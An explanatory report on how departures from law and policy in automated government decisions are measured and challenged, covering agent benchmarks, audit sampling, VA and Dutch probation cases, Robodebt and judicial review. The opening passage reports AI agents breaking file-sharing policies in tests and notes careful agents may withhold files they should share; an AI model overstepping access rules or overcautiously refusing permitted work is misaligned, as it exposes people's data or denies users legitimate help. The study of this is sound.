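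Wu and Gong then added general rules to the prompt, still without revealing which files or people the rules applied to. The overall violation rate in the risky cases fell from 95% to 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the policy in 25% of the risky cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%. The general rules evidently made some models more careful, but a careful agent may also hold back files it ought to share.

A separate checking program with access to the hidden facts caught 267 of the 304 violations in the first experiment and wrongly flagged five harmless actions. Wu and Gong gave it complete records and wrote its checks for the same eight kinds of violation they were testing. Few organisations have records that complete. In a benefits office, an illness may be missing from the file, and then neither the agent nor the checker can take it into account.

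### Newer models and harder tests

Developers have released stronger models since these experiments, and researchers have written harder tests. Sierra's banking test requires an agent to find the right policy among 698 documents before acting on it. When Sierra released the test, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the tasks. The best result was only 40% even when Sierra gave the models the exact documents they needed, so finding the policy was only part of the difficulty. By the start of December 2026, the top score had risen from about 25% to 51.3%, achieved by Qwen3.8 Max, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

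Another test measures task completion and rule-following separately. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes the test's 657 office tasks in 40 simulated applications, such as email and customer records. In the latest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, Gemini 4 Neon completed about 94% of the objectives, but its score drops to 79.3% when an objective counts only if the agent broke none of the business rules. Some small, older models broke almost no rules, probably because they completed few tasks.

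Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), which covers eight areas of business, may have the results most relevant to public administration. In July the best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 51% of the tasks. It passed 79% of the individual checks, but an agent fails a task if it misses any check. Scores were lowest in human resources (26%) and IT service management (28%), where the work involves the most policy, and much higher for email (58%). Newer models have probably improved on these figures, as they have in banking.

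### What simulated customers can show

In a simulation, developers can give an agent the same case a hundred times, or change one fact while keeping the rest the same. A simulation also has an answer key, which real decisions lack, so it is well suited to testing a new model before a company switches to it, as long as someone has checked the key against the policy.

The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues measured an error rate of 40% for the customer in the retail tasks, including critical errors in 12%. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated phone limits what the customer can do, the figures were 16% and 6%. OpenRouter reports that its simulated customer sometimes ends a conversation too early or reveals its hidden instructions, and that replacing it with another model shifts every score. Real customers may also be frightened, confused or unable to explain their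 circumstances in the agent's language, and tests leave out such customers unless the designers think to include them.

A score on these tests also doesn't measure an outcome gap, because researchers choose tasks to be difficult, not to match an organisation's caseload. Suppose an agent decides 98% of routine cases correctly but only 40% of unusual ones. If half the tasks in a test are unusual, the agent scores 69%. If only 2% of an agency's real cases are unusual, it decides about 97% correctly. But more than a third of its mistakes would be in those unusual cases, which in a welfare system may involve the people with the most complicated lives. To work out either figure for its own system, the agency would need to know how many unusual cases it has and the right decision in each.

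## How are departures found, and how common are they?

To find departures in a working system, an auditor needs a sample of real cases and a standard drawn from the law or the published policy. If the auditor instead tests against the system's business rules, or the agency's own reading of the law, any mistake in them will go undetected. Quality checks in Australia missed the unlawful cancellations for over two years for this reason.

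### Two checklists for one benefit

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to the families of veterans who died because of their military service. A fixed-rule program grants thousands of these claims a year with no human involvement. It applies its rules to data from scanned death certificates and application forms, then produces the decision, the payment and the letter. Any claim it cannot grant goes to staff.

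The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), which runs the benefit, uses one quality checklist for staff decisions and another for automated ones. The staff checklist covers what the law and VBA's procedures manual require, such as a complete summary of the evidence. The automation checklist mostly covers whether the program read the data correctly, followed its rules and was right to grant the claim. Yet VBA officials agreed that the same law and manual apply to both kinds of decision.

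In *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), the VA's inspector general checked 160 automated grants against the law and the manual.

| Requirement | Source | Failures in 160 cases |
|---|---|---|
| The decision lists the evidence | Statute and manual | 160 |
| The decision explains its reasons at length | Manual, until March 2025 | 159 |
| The letter lists findings in the survivor's favour | Statute and regulation | 145 |
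| An internal summary lists conditions in the right order | Manual | 134 |
| The payment is correct | Statute | 9 |

The process gap was close to 100%, but most of the survivors were entitled to the money. The nine payment errors suggest a rate of about 5% across all automated grants that year, though with so few errors the estimate is rough (90% confidence interval 1.5% to 8.8%). VA OIG cautiously reported "at least 2 percent". WFDD, a radio station, put the process figure in the headline of its report, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026), where readers could easily mistake it for an outcome gap.

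The count also depends on which requirements the auditor includes. VBA deleted the rule about long explanations from its manual in March 2025, after the inspectors had shared their findings, so the same 159 decisions would comply with that part of the manual today. VBA also disputed the inspectors' legal findings, replying that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not say which document must contain them, although its own staff had earlier agreed with the inspectors.

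VBA defended its shorter checklist by saying that staff checklists look for "human variance", which a program does not have. That is a good reason to check fewer automated letters, but someone still has to compare at least one with the law. A VBA analyst had reported in April 2020 that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. VBA closed the report the same month without changing anything.

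### How many cases are enough?

A reviewer with the right standard will see a fault that affects every case in the first file. Rare faults take more work. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that n random cases include no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the auditor needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Random cases needed |
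|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, an auditor needs to check a random sample of roughly 3 divided by the error rate. If the auditor finds no errors in n random cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The size of the caseload hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

These numbers are only enough to catch one error. An auditor who wants to understand a rare problem can sample extra cases from the groups most likely to have it. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, of which 2,000 concern people with irregular earnings. It gets 20% of those decisions wrong, but only 0.1% of the rest, for an overall error rate of about 0.5%.

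| | Irregular earnings | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 400 | 98 |
| Errors expected in a random sample of 598 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Errors expected in a sample of 299 from each group | 60 | 0.3 |

The simple random sample finds about three errors, too few to reveal a pattern. The divided sample finds about 60, nearly all in one group. The auditor must then weight the results, because 10% of the divided sample is wrong but only 0.5% of the caseload is. Each sampled case from the larger group represents 328 decisions, so one chance error there would add 328 to the estimated number of errors. The method therefore gives a good estimate for the risky group and a less precise one for everyone else.

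It also relies on the auditor choosing the right group. VA OIG suspected that the program made more mistakes when high blood pressure had contributed to the death, so it took half its sample from those claims, although they made up only 12% of all claims. VBA complained that the inspectors did not explain how the two groups compared. If the inspectors excluded the same share of each group as out of scope, the published total fits five payment errors among the 80 blood pressure claims and four among the other 80, which would be too small a difference to support the suspicion.

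### Comparing systems, logs and pairs

When an agency replaces a system, it can run the old and new versions on the same cases and investigate every disagreement. The agency doesn't need to know the correct decisions beforehand, but this method misses any error that the two systems share. Suppose the old system gets 300 of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong and the new one gets 200 wrong, including 150 of the same cases. The two disagree on 200 cases. Investigators who check them all will find the 50 errors that only the new system makes, but none of the 150 that both systems make.

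The two systems are especially at risk of sharing errors if the agency copies its old records into the new one. *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2026) warns that errors could carry over in this way for federal employees, who had over 233,000 pay transactions outstanding in September 2025. Running two systems is also expensive and complex, so the government has since cut about three years from its schedule for moving departments to the new one.

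Event logs record what happened in a case and when, so an auditor can compare them with the steps that policy requires. This makes missing steps easy to find, but not steps that were recorded without being properly carried out. VA's disability rating software, another fixed-rule system, warns staff about possible mistakes and suggests ratings. Staff must enter a reason to override it, so a test for missing reasons would have found almost nothing wrong.

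VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) assessed 244 of the roughly 50,800 overrides that staff made in six months, focusing on those about repeat medical examinations and those about rating the same symptoms twice. It estimated that, of about 26,600 overrides of these two types, 5,200 should not have been made and another 4,700 were correct but inadequately justified. VBA had never published guidance on what a justification should contain, and its quality teams had stopped reviewing overrides by 2020.

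VA OIG found that the other 24,100 overrides were all warranted after checking only 46 of them. If those 46 were a simple random sample, up to about 6% of the 24,100, or roughly 1,500, could have been unwarranted.

A paired test uses two cases that differ in one fact. If the fact should be irrelevant, as nationality should have been in the Dutch childcare scores, the system should treat both cases alike. If the fact should matter, the results may need to differ. Testers can invent the pairs, so they don't have to wait for a rare combination to turn up. But paired tests won't reveal a fault that affects both cases equally. For example, Robodebt's income averaging would have produced the same false debt for two people who differed only in nationality.

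Outsiders can rarely run such tests because they seldom have the necessary access to the system. Through public records requests and months of negotiation, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained a machine-learning model that Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients for risk, along with its source code and training data. These let a researcher change one detail about an invented recipient, see how the score changes and look for the reason in the data. The journalists contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam gave them this much access, so their findings may not apply to the cities that refused.

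### What appeals leave out

Someone outside the agency decides appeals, but sees only the cases that people choose to contest. Suppose an agency refuses 2,000 applicants, 200 of them wrongly. If 30% of the wrongly refused appeal and 5% of the others do, the tribunal hears 150 cases. A tribunal that always got the answer right would allow 60 of them, or 40%, although only 10% of all the refusals were wrong.

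| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 60 / 150 | 40% |
| Successful appeals as a share of refusals | 60 / 2,000 | 3% |
| True share of refusals that were wrong | 200 / 2,000 | 10% |

An error rate estimated from the tribunal's figures could be four times the true rate or less than a third of it. The figures also leave out errors in the applicant's favour, because people who receive too much have no reason to appeal.

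Some people do not appeal because they don't know that a system was involved. *The Inscrutable Code* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) quotes the researcher Joanna Redden as saying that people often find out only when something goes wrong or a controversy becomes public. Even an appeal may not expose the fault. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) found that courts, tribunals and ombudsmen struggle with such cases because agencies disclose too little, the law has gaps and reviewers lack technical expertise.

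Auditors can use complaints to decide where to look. In November 2023, the Department of Veterans Affairs' Office of Inspector General received a report that a disability payment calculator was giving wrong amounts. Inspectors entered the situations described in the report and confirmed the errors, according to Dayton Daily News' *VA's disability calculator produced wrong results, costing some vets thousands of dollars*. Because they used test scenarios instead of veterans' actual claims, they could not show how many people the calculator had underpaid.

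### A formula that was never right

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and offenders. From 2018 they used OxRec, a statistical tool that uses details such as age, income and drug use to estimate a person's chance of reoffending within one or two years. In recent years they used it more than 43,500 times a year. In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) compared the program's source code with the formula that OxRec's developers had published, and reported its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*.

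The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so the program rated prisoners too low and non-prisoners too high. They had also entered the wrong weight for drug problems, 0.512 instead of 0.571. Another mistake put people who had been detained for less than six months in the non-prisoner group. Because of the swap, these people still got the prisoner formula, which was the right one for them. If the programmers had corrected only the swap, these people would have got the wrong formula.

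The probation service had also left serious mental illness out of the tool, because it had no data on such illness during testing. The tool therefore scored everyone as if they had no conditions such as psychosis. A paired test would have revealed this, because two people who differed only in whether they had psychosis would have received the same score.

The inspectors measured the combined effect by running the correct and faulty versions on every possible set of answers, more than 2.9 million.

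| Risk category from the faulty version | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The faulty version gave the wrong category for about 21% of the combinations in the first column. The simulation counts a very rare combination of age, income and education as heavily as a common one, so this figure is not the share of people misclassified. The inspectors did not check which real cases the errors had affected. Even so, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid press release *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026) put the error at about a quarter of the service's recommendations. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system was wrong 20% of the time. Running both versions on the answers in past cases would give a better estimate.

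The simulation also used the published formula as its reference standard, so it could not show whether the formula itself was sound. In an earlier test on Dutch data, a randomly chosen reoffender had a 68% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, compared with 75% in the original Swedish study and 50% for a coin toss. The inspectorate also concluded that using neighbourhood and income without safeguards broke the ban on discrimination, so even a perfect copy of the formula would have had this legal problem.

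The coding errors made the program's probability at least slightly wrong for every combination, so anyone who worked out a single case by hand from the published formula could have noticed them. The probation service stopped using OxRec after the inspectorate published its findings in February 2026.

### Audits of controls

Many public auditors examine how an agency manages a system instead of re-deciding its cases. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit chose nine systems of varying complexity, partly because they affected many people or carried high risks. It assessed each against a framework of basic requirements that it had developed the year before because the government had none.

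The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that three met all the basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). These three assess drivers' medical fitness, match traffic fines to number plates and check benefit payments. The other six fell short in different ways. For example, the police had not checked a crime-forecasting system for bias, and the national identity office could not independently verify that its software judged passport photographs correctly. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

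Such failures make errors more likely and harder to notice, but they do not show how many decisions were wrong. An agency can pay every benefit correctly despite poor access controls, or apply the wrong rule in a well-documented program. The auditors did not name OxRec, although it was in use when they did this work.

More recent audits have found similar weaknesses. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the vendor of a facial recognition system, which will verify people's identity for online services, tested it on a sample that was too small and did not represent Ontario's population. The ministry had not dealt with these gaps. Region (2026) reported that Australia's national auditor found that Services Australia's systems limited the agency's ability to assess age pension claims correctly.

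Nobody knows how common departures are across government, partly because there is no complete list of systems to sample from. The Dutch audit office counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Only 5% were in the official register, and agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half. Auditors also tend to choose systems that already look risky. Scandals are an even worse guide to how common departures are. Michigan's MiDAS had an 85% reversal rate in computer-only cases, but researchers studied it because it had failed.

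### Do people do better?

People also make many mistakes. Some of the best figures come from US food assistance, where reviewers re-decide a random sample of cases every year. The US agriculture department put the national payment error rate at 10.62% for the 2025 financial year (USDA 2026), slightly below 10.93% the year before (USDA 2025). Only ten states had rates below 6%, including Nebraska at 5.9%, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025*. The state agencies' association cautions that the rates are complex and can fluctuate widely (APHSA 2026).

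The 10.62% error rate for food assistance and the 5% rate for VA's death benefits measure different things, so they do not show that VA's program is twice as accurate. The food assistance rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by the total value of benefits. The VA rate is the share of decisions with an error of any size. If 100 households are each due $200 and ten of them receive $20 too much, 10% of the decisions are wrong but only about 1% of the money is. Food assistance caseworkers also use software, so their rate does not measure the accuracy of people working alone.

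VA staff have made serious errors too. VA OIG (2026), an inspector general's report on staff decisions to reduce veterans' disability ratings, estimated that uncorrected mistakes would cause at least $964,000 in improper payments a month. About a third of the cases had errors, according to American Legion Department of California's *One third of veteran disability reduction cases had errors*. A single person can also repeat a mistake on a large scale. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) concerns an employee whose role VBA considered the last line of defence against errors.

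Many decisions combine both sources of error. In 2023 inspectors found errors in 27% of 60 blood pressure claims that VA had processed with the help of automation. If the 60 claims were a random sample, the true rate could have been from about 17% to 39%. *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023) reports that summary sheets left out medicines or contained wrong readings. The people who relied on those sheets had the same problem as a caseworker with an incomplete asylum summary.

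In the override study, by contrast, when staff rejected the software's warning or result, they were right about 90% of the time. This is evidence that people can correct a system, but it does not show how often the software was wrong, because the inspectors did not count the warnings and results that staff accepted.

Even two measurements of the same staff can differ widely. Canada's auditor general found that tax agency staff answered business tax and general benefits questions accurately just over 54% of the time. The responsible minister, Wayne Long, replied that the agency's own checks put accuracy at about 90%, and that the auditor's sample was small compared with 30 million calls a year, CJME reported. The number of calls is a weak objection, because a random sample of only 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points whether the agency receives a million calls or 30 million.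 More likely, the two sets of reviewers checked different questions or applied different standards.

Programs usually get the easier cases, which is the biggest obstacle to comparing them fairly with staff. VA's program decides only the claims that fit its rules and leaves the rest to staff. Suppose a program decides 800 simple claims and gets 2% wrong, while staff decide 200 difficult ones and get 15% wrong. The program appears far more accurate, even if staff would have gotten only 1% of the simple claims wrong. To compare the two fairly, VA could give staff a random share of the claims that the program is able to decide, then have reviewers check both sets against the law without knowing whether staff or the program decided each claim.

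## When is an automated decision outside the law?

An audit can show that a system departs from official policy, but not every departure is unlawful. Public bodies have only the powers the law gives them, and any act beyond those powers is ultra vires. In Britain, Australia and other countries whose law derives from England's, people can challenge such acts through judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully.

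Suppose a statute lets a council charge up to £5 for parking. A £5 charge may be foolish if it drives shoppers away, but the council has the power to set it. If the council charges £6, it exceeds its legal powers (acts ultra vires), even if everyone likes how it spends the money. A court normally cancels an unlawful decision and leaves the council to decide again.

Judges will also overturn a decision that no reasonable authority could have made. In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal in London considered the fixed-rule program that calculates Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit. If an employer paid wages early because of a weekend or bank holiday, the program could count two paydays in one month and none in the next, so the claimant's benefit swung up and down. The court held that the government's refusal to fix this was irrational. *The application of public law values and principles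 in automated governance* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice, lists the case among the first judicial reviews of automated government. Irrationality is hard to prove, but claimants don't have to prove it when they rely on other grounds of review.

### Who has the power to decide?

Many statutes give a power to one person, such as a minister. No minister could decide every case, so English courts accept that officials may act in the minister's name. In his lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025) warned against assuming that a program may do so too. This may not matter if the software only helps an official who makes up her own mind. But if no person takes part in individual cases, a claimant can argue that the person Parliament chose did not make the decision.

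A legislature can settle in advance whether an automated decision is lawful. Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, for example, lets computer programs make decisions that count as the agency's own. Other statutes often don't mention programs because the legislators hadn't thought of them. This omission doesn't by itself forbid automation, so a court has to look at what the statute requires the decision-maker to do.

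### A condition that only a person can meet

A garnishee order makes a third party, such as a bank, hand over a debtor's money. Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines for the Australian state of New South Wales, can issue these orders for unpaid fines without going to court. It issued 6,905 in the 2010–11 financial year and 1,517,748 in 2017–18, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024). From January 2016, a program following fixed rules chose the debtors and sent the orders to the banks overnight, and no official had to approve them. Revenue NSW had typically sent each person at least three notices about the fine, but it did not warn them of the order, and some people found out at the till that they could not pay for their groceries.

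Under the New South Wales Fines Act, Revenue NSW may issue an order "only if satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement. The debtor must have received a notice and not paid, and suspending a driving licence or car registration must have failed or been unavailable. A program can check these facts. But the Ombudsman's barristers and the state's Solicitor General, who advised Revenue NSW, agreed that only a person can be "satisfied", because it is a state of mind. The NSW Ombudsman therefore found that Revenue NSW had acted contrary to law from January 2016 to March 2019. The finding did not depend on whether the program had picked the wrong debtors. The process gap for these orders was 100%, though the outcome gap may have been small.

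In March 2019 Revenue NSW added approval by an official as the last step of the process. The official received a daily report, typically covering thousands of people, with a traffic light for each rule. If all the lights were green, the official approved the whole batch. The program had already applied the same rules when it selected the debtors, so the lights should have been green unless the software contained an error. The report was therefore a check on the code and gave the official almost no information about the cases. For the period from March 2019 to March 2022, the Ombudsman called the conduct "wrong" but not contrary to law. Officials might have been making lawful decisions, but the system did not give them a clear and complete basis for those decisions or properly record them.

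Revenue NSW later added an explanation of each light, a reminder that officials did not have to issue the orders, and a box to tick confirming that they had read the report and were satisfied. The lawyers disagreed about whether this was enough.

| Question | Ombudsman's barristers | Solicitor General |
|---|---|---|
| Can one official approve many orders together? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the official simply accept the green lights? | No | No |
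| Must the official first consider seizing property or placing a charge on land instead? | Yes | No |
| Can the official decide against any enforcement? | Probably | No |
| Did the system comply with the Act after the changes of 2022? | No | Yes |

The Ombudsman followed the Solicitor General, partly because that opinion had answered the barristers' arguments, and made no finding against the system after March 2022. But he was wary of the Solicitor General's view that the Act demands less from officials because they make so many decisions under it. He pointed out that the numbers were high because of the automation, so they could not show what Parliament had intended in 1996. Checking individual orders would also have been possible. At one minute each, the 1.5 million orders of 2017–18 would have taken about 25,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 15 full-time staff.

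No court has ruled on the disagreement, and an ombudsman's finding is weaker than a judgment because it does not cancel the orders. According to the NSW Government, Revenue NSW promised to carry out all the recommendations.

### A debt without evidence

The Robodebt scheme raised debts without the proof that the law required. Deanna Amato challenged a debt that the scheme had calculated by averaging her income for the 2012 financial year. According to the November 2019 court orders quoted in the Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the decision-maker had "no probative material" (evidence capable of proving a point) to support the assumption that she had earned the same amount each fortnight, and so could not have been satisfied that she owed the sum claimed. The 10% penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were also unlawful.

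Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, said in *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'* (2019) that both sides had agreed to the orders. It explained that the case never reached a full hearing because the government conceded that averaging was unlawful and paid her A$92 in interest. As a result, no judge had to address arguments in the scheme's defence.

A class action later extended the result to everyone in the same position. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy declared that a debt decision was "not validly made" if it met all of these conditions:

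- the person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight;
- the government assumed that they had earned more in a fortnight than they reported;
- it reached that figure by averaging tax office data over a longer period;
- it had no other evidence for the assumption, such as evidence that the person's pay was steady.

The declaration concerns the evidence for a debt, not the accuracy of the amount. Averaging gives the right debt for someone who hid a steady income all year, but the decision is still invalid if the average was the department's only evidence. In principle, the department could collect payslips and make a lawful decision for the same amount. An auditor who measured only the outcome gap would count the invalid decision as correct.

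A decision can be invalid even if no one acted in bad faith. Murphy thought the applicants could prove that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. The declaration did not require him to decide whether they knew.

### Discretion tied in advance

If a statute says that an official "may" do something, the official must be willing to consider the individual case. An authority that commits itself beforehand to a fixed answer has "fettered" its discretion, which is unlawful. The authority can still have a general policy. In *British Oxygen* (1971), a ministry that could give grants for equipment had decided not to fund any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld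 the policy because the ministry had been prepared to listen to arguments for an exception.

The £25 rule would be easy to program, but whether the program fettered the ministry's discretion would depend on what happened to an applicant who asked for an exception. Australia's automatic cancellations of job seekers' payments failed on this point, because an officer who found no excuse for a missed duty could not stop the cancellation. *Velesaca* suggests that adding a person does not always solve the problem, since the immigration officers there were allegedly refusing release routinely.

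Sales suggests that a decision made with software could be lawful if an official can show meaningful oversight of it. The official needs the authority and competence to change the result, and must have considered all the relevant data. These tests apply equally to a fixed-rule program, a statistical score and a language model. Sales also sees value in automation, because courts increasingly accept that applying a policy consistently is part of good administration.

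### The wrong factors

A decision-maker must consider every factor the statute requires and none that it rules out, and may use or ignore the rest. A reviewer can check this fairly easily in a fixed-rule program, because each condition either appears in the code or does not. A learned model is harder to check, because a permitted input can act as a proxy for a forbidden one, and nobody may be able to tell how much any input affected a particular decision.

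Sales would have courts ask whether officials had considered several questions about the system they relied on: whether someone can explain and justify how each input relates to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the system is in live use, which important facts it leaves out, and how sure anyone is that its inputs cause what it predicts. An official can also err by using a sound score for the wrong purpose. For example, if an agency built a score to choose which benefit claims to check, that score would be an irrelevant factor in deciding whether a claimant had committed fraud.

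The Home Office's visa tool could have tested this ground, but no judge ruled on it.

### A letter that was not a decision

Judicial review usually starts from a decision, but it can be hard to tell whether a computer's output is one, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows. In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a template, and a computer turned them into a letter that went out without the officer reading it.

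In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115 from Pintarich by 30 January 2015, a sum that it said included interest. This was about A$318,000 less than the total on his account. He showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had issued the letter in error, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest.

All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them nevertheless held that the tax office had never decided to cancel the interest. In their view, a decision under this power required someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such mix-ups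 were unlikely to happen often.

Justice Kerr disagreed on both points. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether people outside the agency would have understood the letter as a decision. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it unread. If officials could disown a letter by describing what they had privately meant, nobody could safely rely on one. He also doubted that the problem would stay rare as agencies automated more of their work.

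Kerr's argument about the future is stronger. The lack of a mental process helped the debtors in New South Wales, where it made the garnishee orders unlawful, but in *Pintarich* it meant that the agency was not bound by its own letter. If courts applied the majority's test to every automated system, an agency could withdraw any favourable result that no official had considered. The majority accepted, however, that their general statement might not suit every issue, and a statute can provide that a program's output counts as a decision.

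Pintarich might also have had a case in contract or estoppel, which can stop someone from going back on a promise that another person has relied on. The judges raised this at the appeal hearing but then ruled that it was too late to add the arguments. Private law can give more protection to people who trust a computer. Air Canada had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's mistake, although nobody at the airline had decided to offer him a refund.

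### When an agency breaks its own policy

The Australian cases concern statutory duties, which an agency cannot waive, but an agency can change its own policies. The leading British case on policies is *Lumba* (2011). From 2006 to 2008 the Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences while it considered deporting them, but it secretly told officials to detain nearly all of them. The Supreme Court held by a majority that this made the detention of two men unlawful. In a passage that Sales quotes, Lord Dyson said that the rule of law "calls for a transparent statement by the executive" of how it will use such broad powers.

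The detention was unlawful because of the process used, but the men received only £1 each because the Home Office could lawfully have detained them under the published policy and would have done so. Australia's employment department later applied similar reasoning when it compensated job seekers.

Software makes it easy for an agency's business rules to conflict with the guidance on its website, because the agency can change the rules in an update without changing the guidance.

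Sales notes that in some circumstances a person has a right to a decision under the policy the state has adopted, even an internal one. But British courts let the government depart from a policy or promise in good faith for genuine policy reasons, and fairness may require it to hear from people who would lose by the change. A coding mistake is not a policy reason, so an agency could hardly use this exception to defend a program that had drifted from the guidance by accident.

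US courts consider what kind of rule the agency broke. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), Joseph Accardi, who faced deportation, alleged that the Attorney General had put him on a list of "unsavory characters" before the immigration appeals board considered his case. Regulations required the board to use its own judgement. The Supreme Court held that the Attorney General had to follow those regulations while they remained in force, although he could change them. Accardi won a chance to prove his allegation, but the courts later accepted that the board had reached its own decision.

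An agency's internal manual has less force than a regulation. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), an official wrongly told a woman that she did not qualify for a social security benefit and did not advise her to apply in writing, which the agency's claims manual required. The Supreme Court refused to award her back payments. It held that the manual was not a regulation and did not bind the agency.

| What the system departed from | Usual legal position |
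|---|---|
| A statute | The decision is unlawful, and the agency cannot excuse itself |
| A US federal regulation | The agency must follow it until it changes it |
| A published UK policy | The agency must follow it unless it has a good reason not to |
| A US agency's internal manual | Often not binding |
| Business rules that conflict with the law | Not binding, and following them is no defence |
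| A company's own terms | A matter for contract and consumer law |

Guidance also cannot override a statute. Officials who followed the British guidance on carers' earnings exactly were still getting the law wrong. Similarly, an agency cannot give itself a new power by publishing guidance more generous than the statute allows, even if a claimant relied on that guidance in good faith.

### Can the existing grounds cope?

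The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, doubts that current law is adequate. Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* quotes its view that judicial review is "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions. The Commission also said that one could reasonably call a legal framework for such decisions "the most significant current challenge in public law".

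Sales is more hopeful. Judges first developed these grounds to keep lower courts within their powers, then adapted them to individual officials and later to large bureaucracies. He sees automation as partly an extension of that history, though it raises harder problems. He would prefer Parliament to give guidance on where automation is appropriate, but parliamentary time is scarce and courts have to decide cases in the meantime. He also argues that no single form of regulation is enough, so judicial review must fill the gaps that other forms leave.

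Rebecca Williams, a law professor at Oxford, took a position between these two in a 2022 article on rethinking administrative law for algorithms. She argued that the existing law could be useful and could help regulators interpret data protection rules, but only if its treatment of technical matters, such as how to measure a system's performance, became more sophisticated.

A British case supports the view that courts can adapt. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, a learned system. Among other faults, the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the court did not accept the supplier's commercial secrecy as an excuse. But the duty to investigate bias came from an act of Parliament, the Equality Act, so the court did not adapt the law entirely on its own. Sales suggests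 that judges could require similar inquiries under the common law, which already requires officials to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding.

The Australian cases point to two separate weaknesses. The problem in *Pintarich* was the legal test, and legislation could solve it by stating when an automated output counts as a decision. In Robodebt, the ordinary rule that a debt requires evidence was enough to defeat the scheme, but more than four years passed before the government had to answer for it in court.

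### Evidence, time and cost

Judicial review relies mainly on written evidence. Courts seldom hear witnesses or order an agency to hand over documents, because the parties usually agree on what happened and argue about the law. In a case about software, the parties may disagree mainly about what happened. A claimant may need the code, the design documents, an expert to explain them and a chance to question the agency's own expert. This makes a normally quick procedure slow and expensive.

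British agencies have a duty of candour, which requires them to disclose the relevant facts even if these damage their case. Sales would apply this duty before a claim begins whenever the challenge concerns an automated system, because a claimant may otherwise not know enough to persuade a judge that there is a case to hear. If there are signs of a systemic fault, he would also require the agency to explain how the system works, instead of requiring the claimant to prove the fault.

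The time limit for bringing a claim is another obstacle. A claimant in England must act promptly, and within three months of the grounds for the claim arising, unless the court allows longer. Australia's unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments went unnoticed for 17 months. Under the English limit, someone whose payment stopped in the first year would have been out of time before anybody noticed the fault. Sales wants judges to extend the limit more readily in such cases.

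The amount at stake for each person is often too small to justify a lawsuit. The judge in *Prygodicz* approved legal costs of A$8.4 million for running the class action up to the settlement. No individual could sensibly have spent that on one debt, but it comes to about A$22 for each of the roughly 381,000 people who had paid. English judicial review has no formal procedure for grouping challenges to the same algorithm. Sales suggests that courts could pick pilot cases or borrow methods from group litigation.

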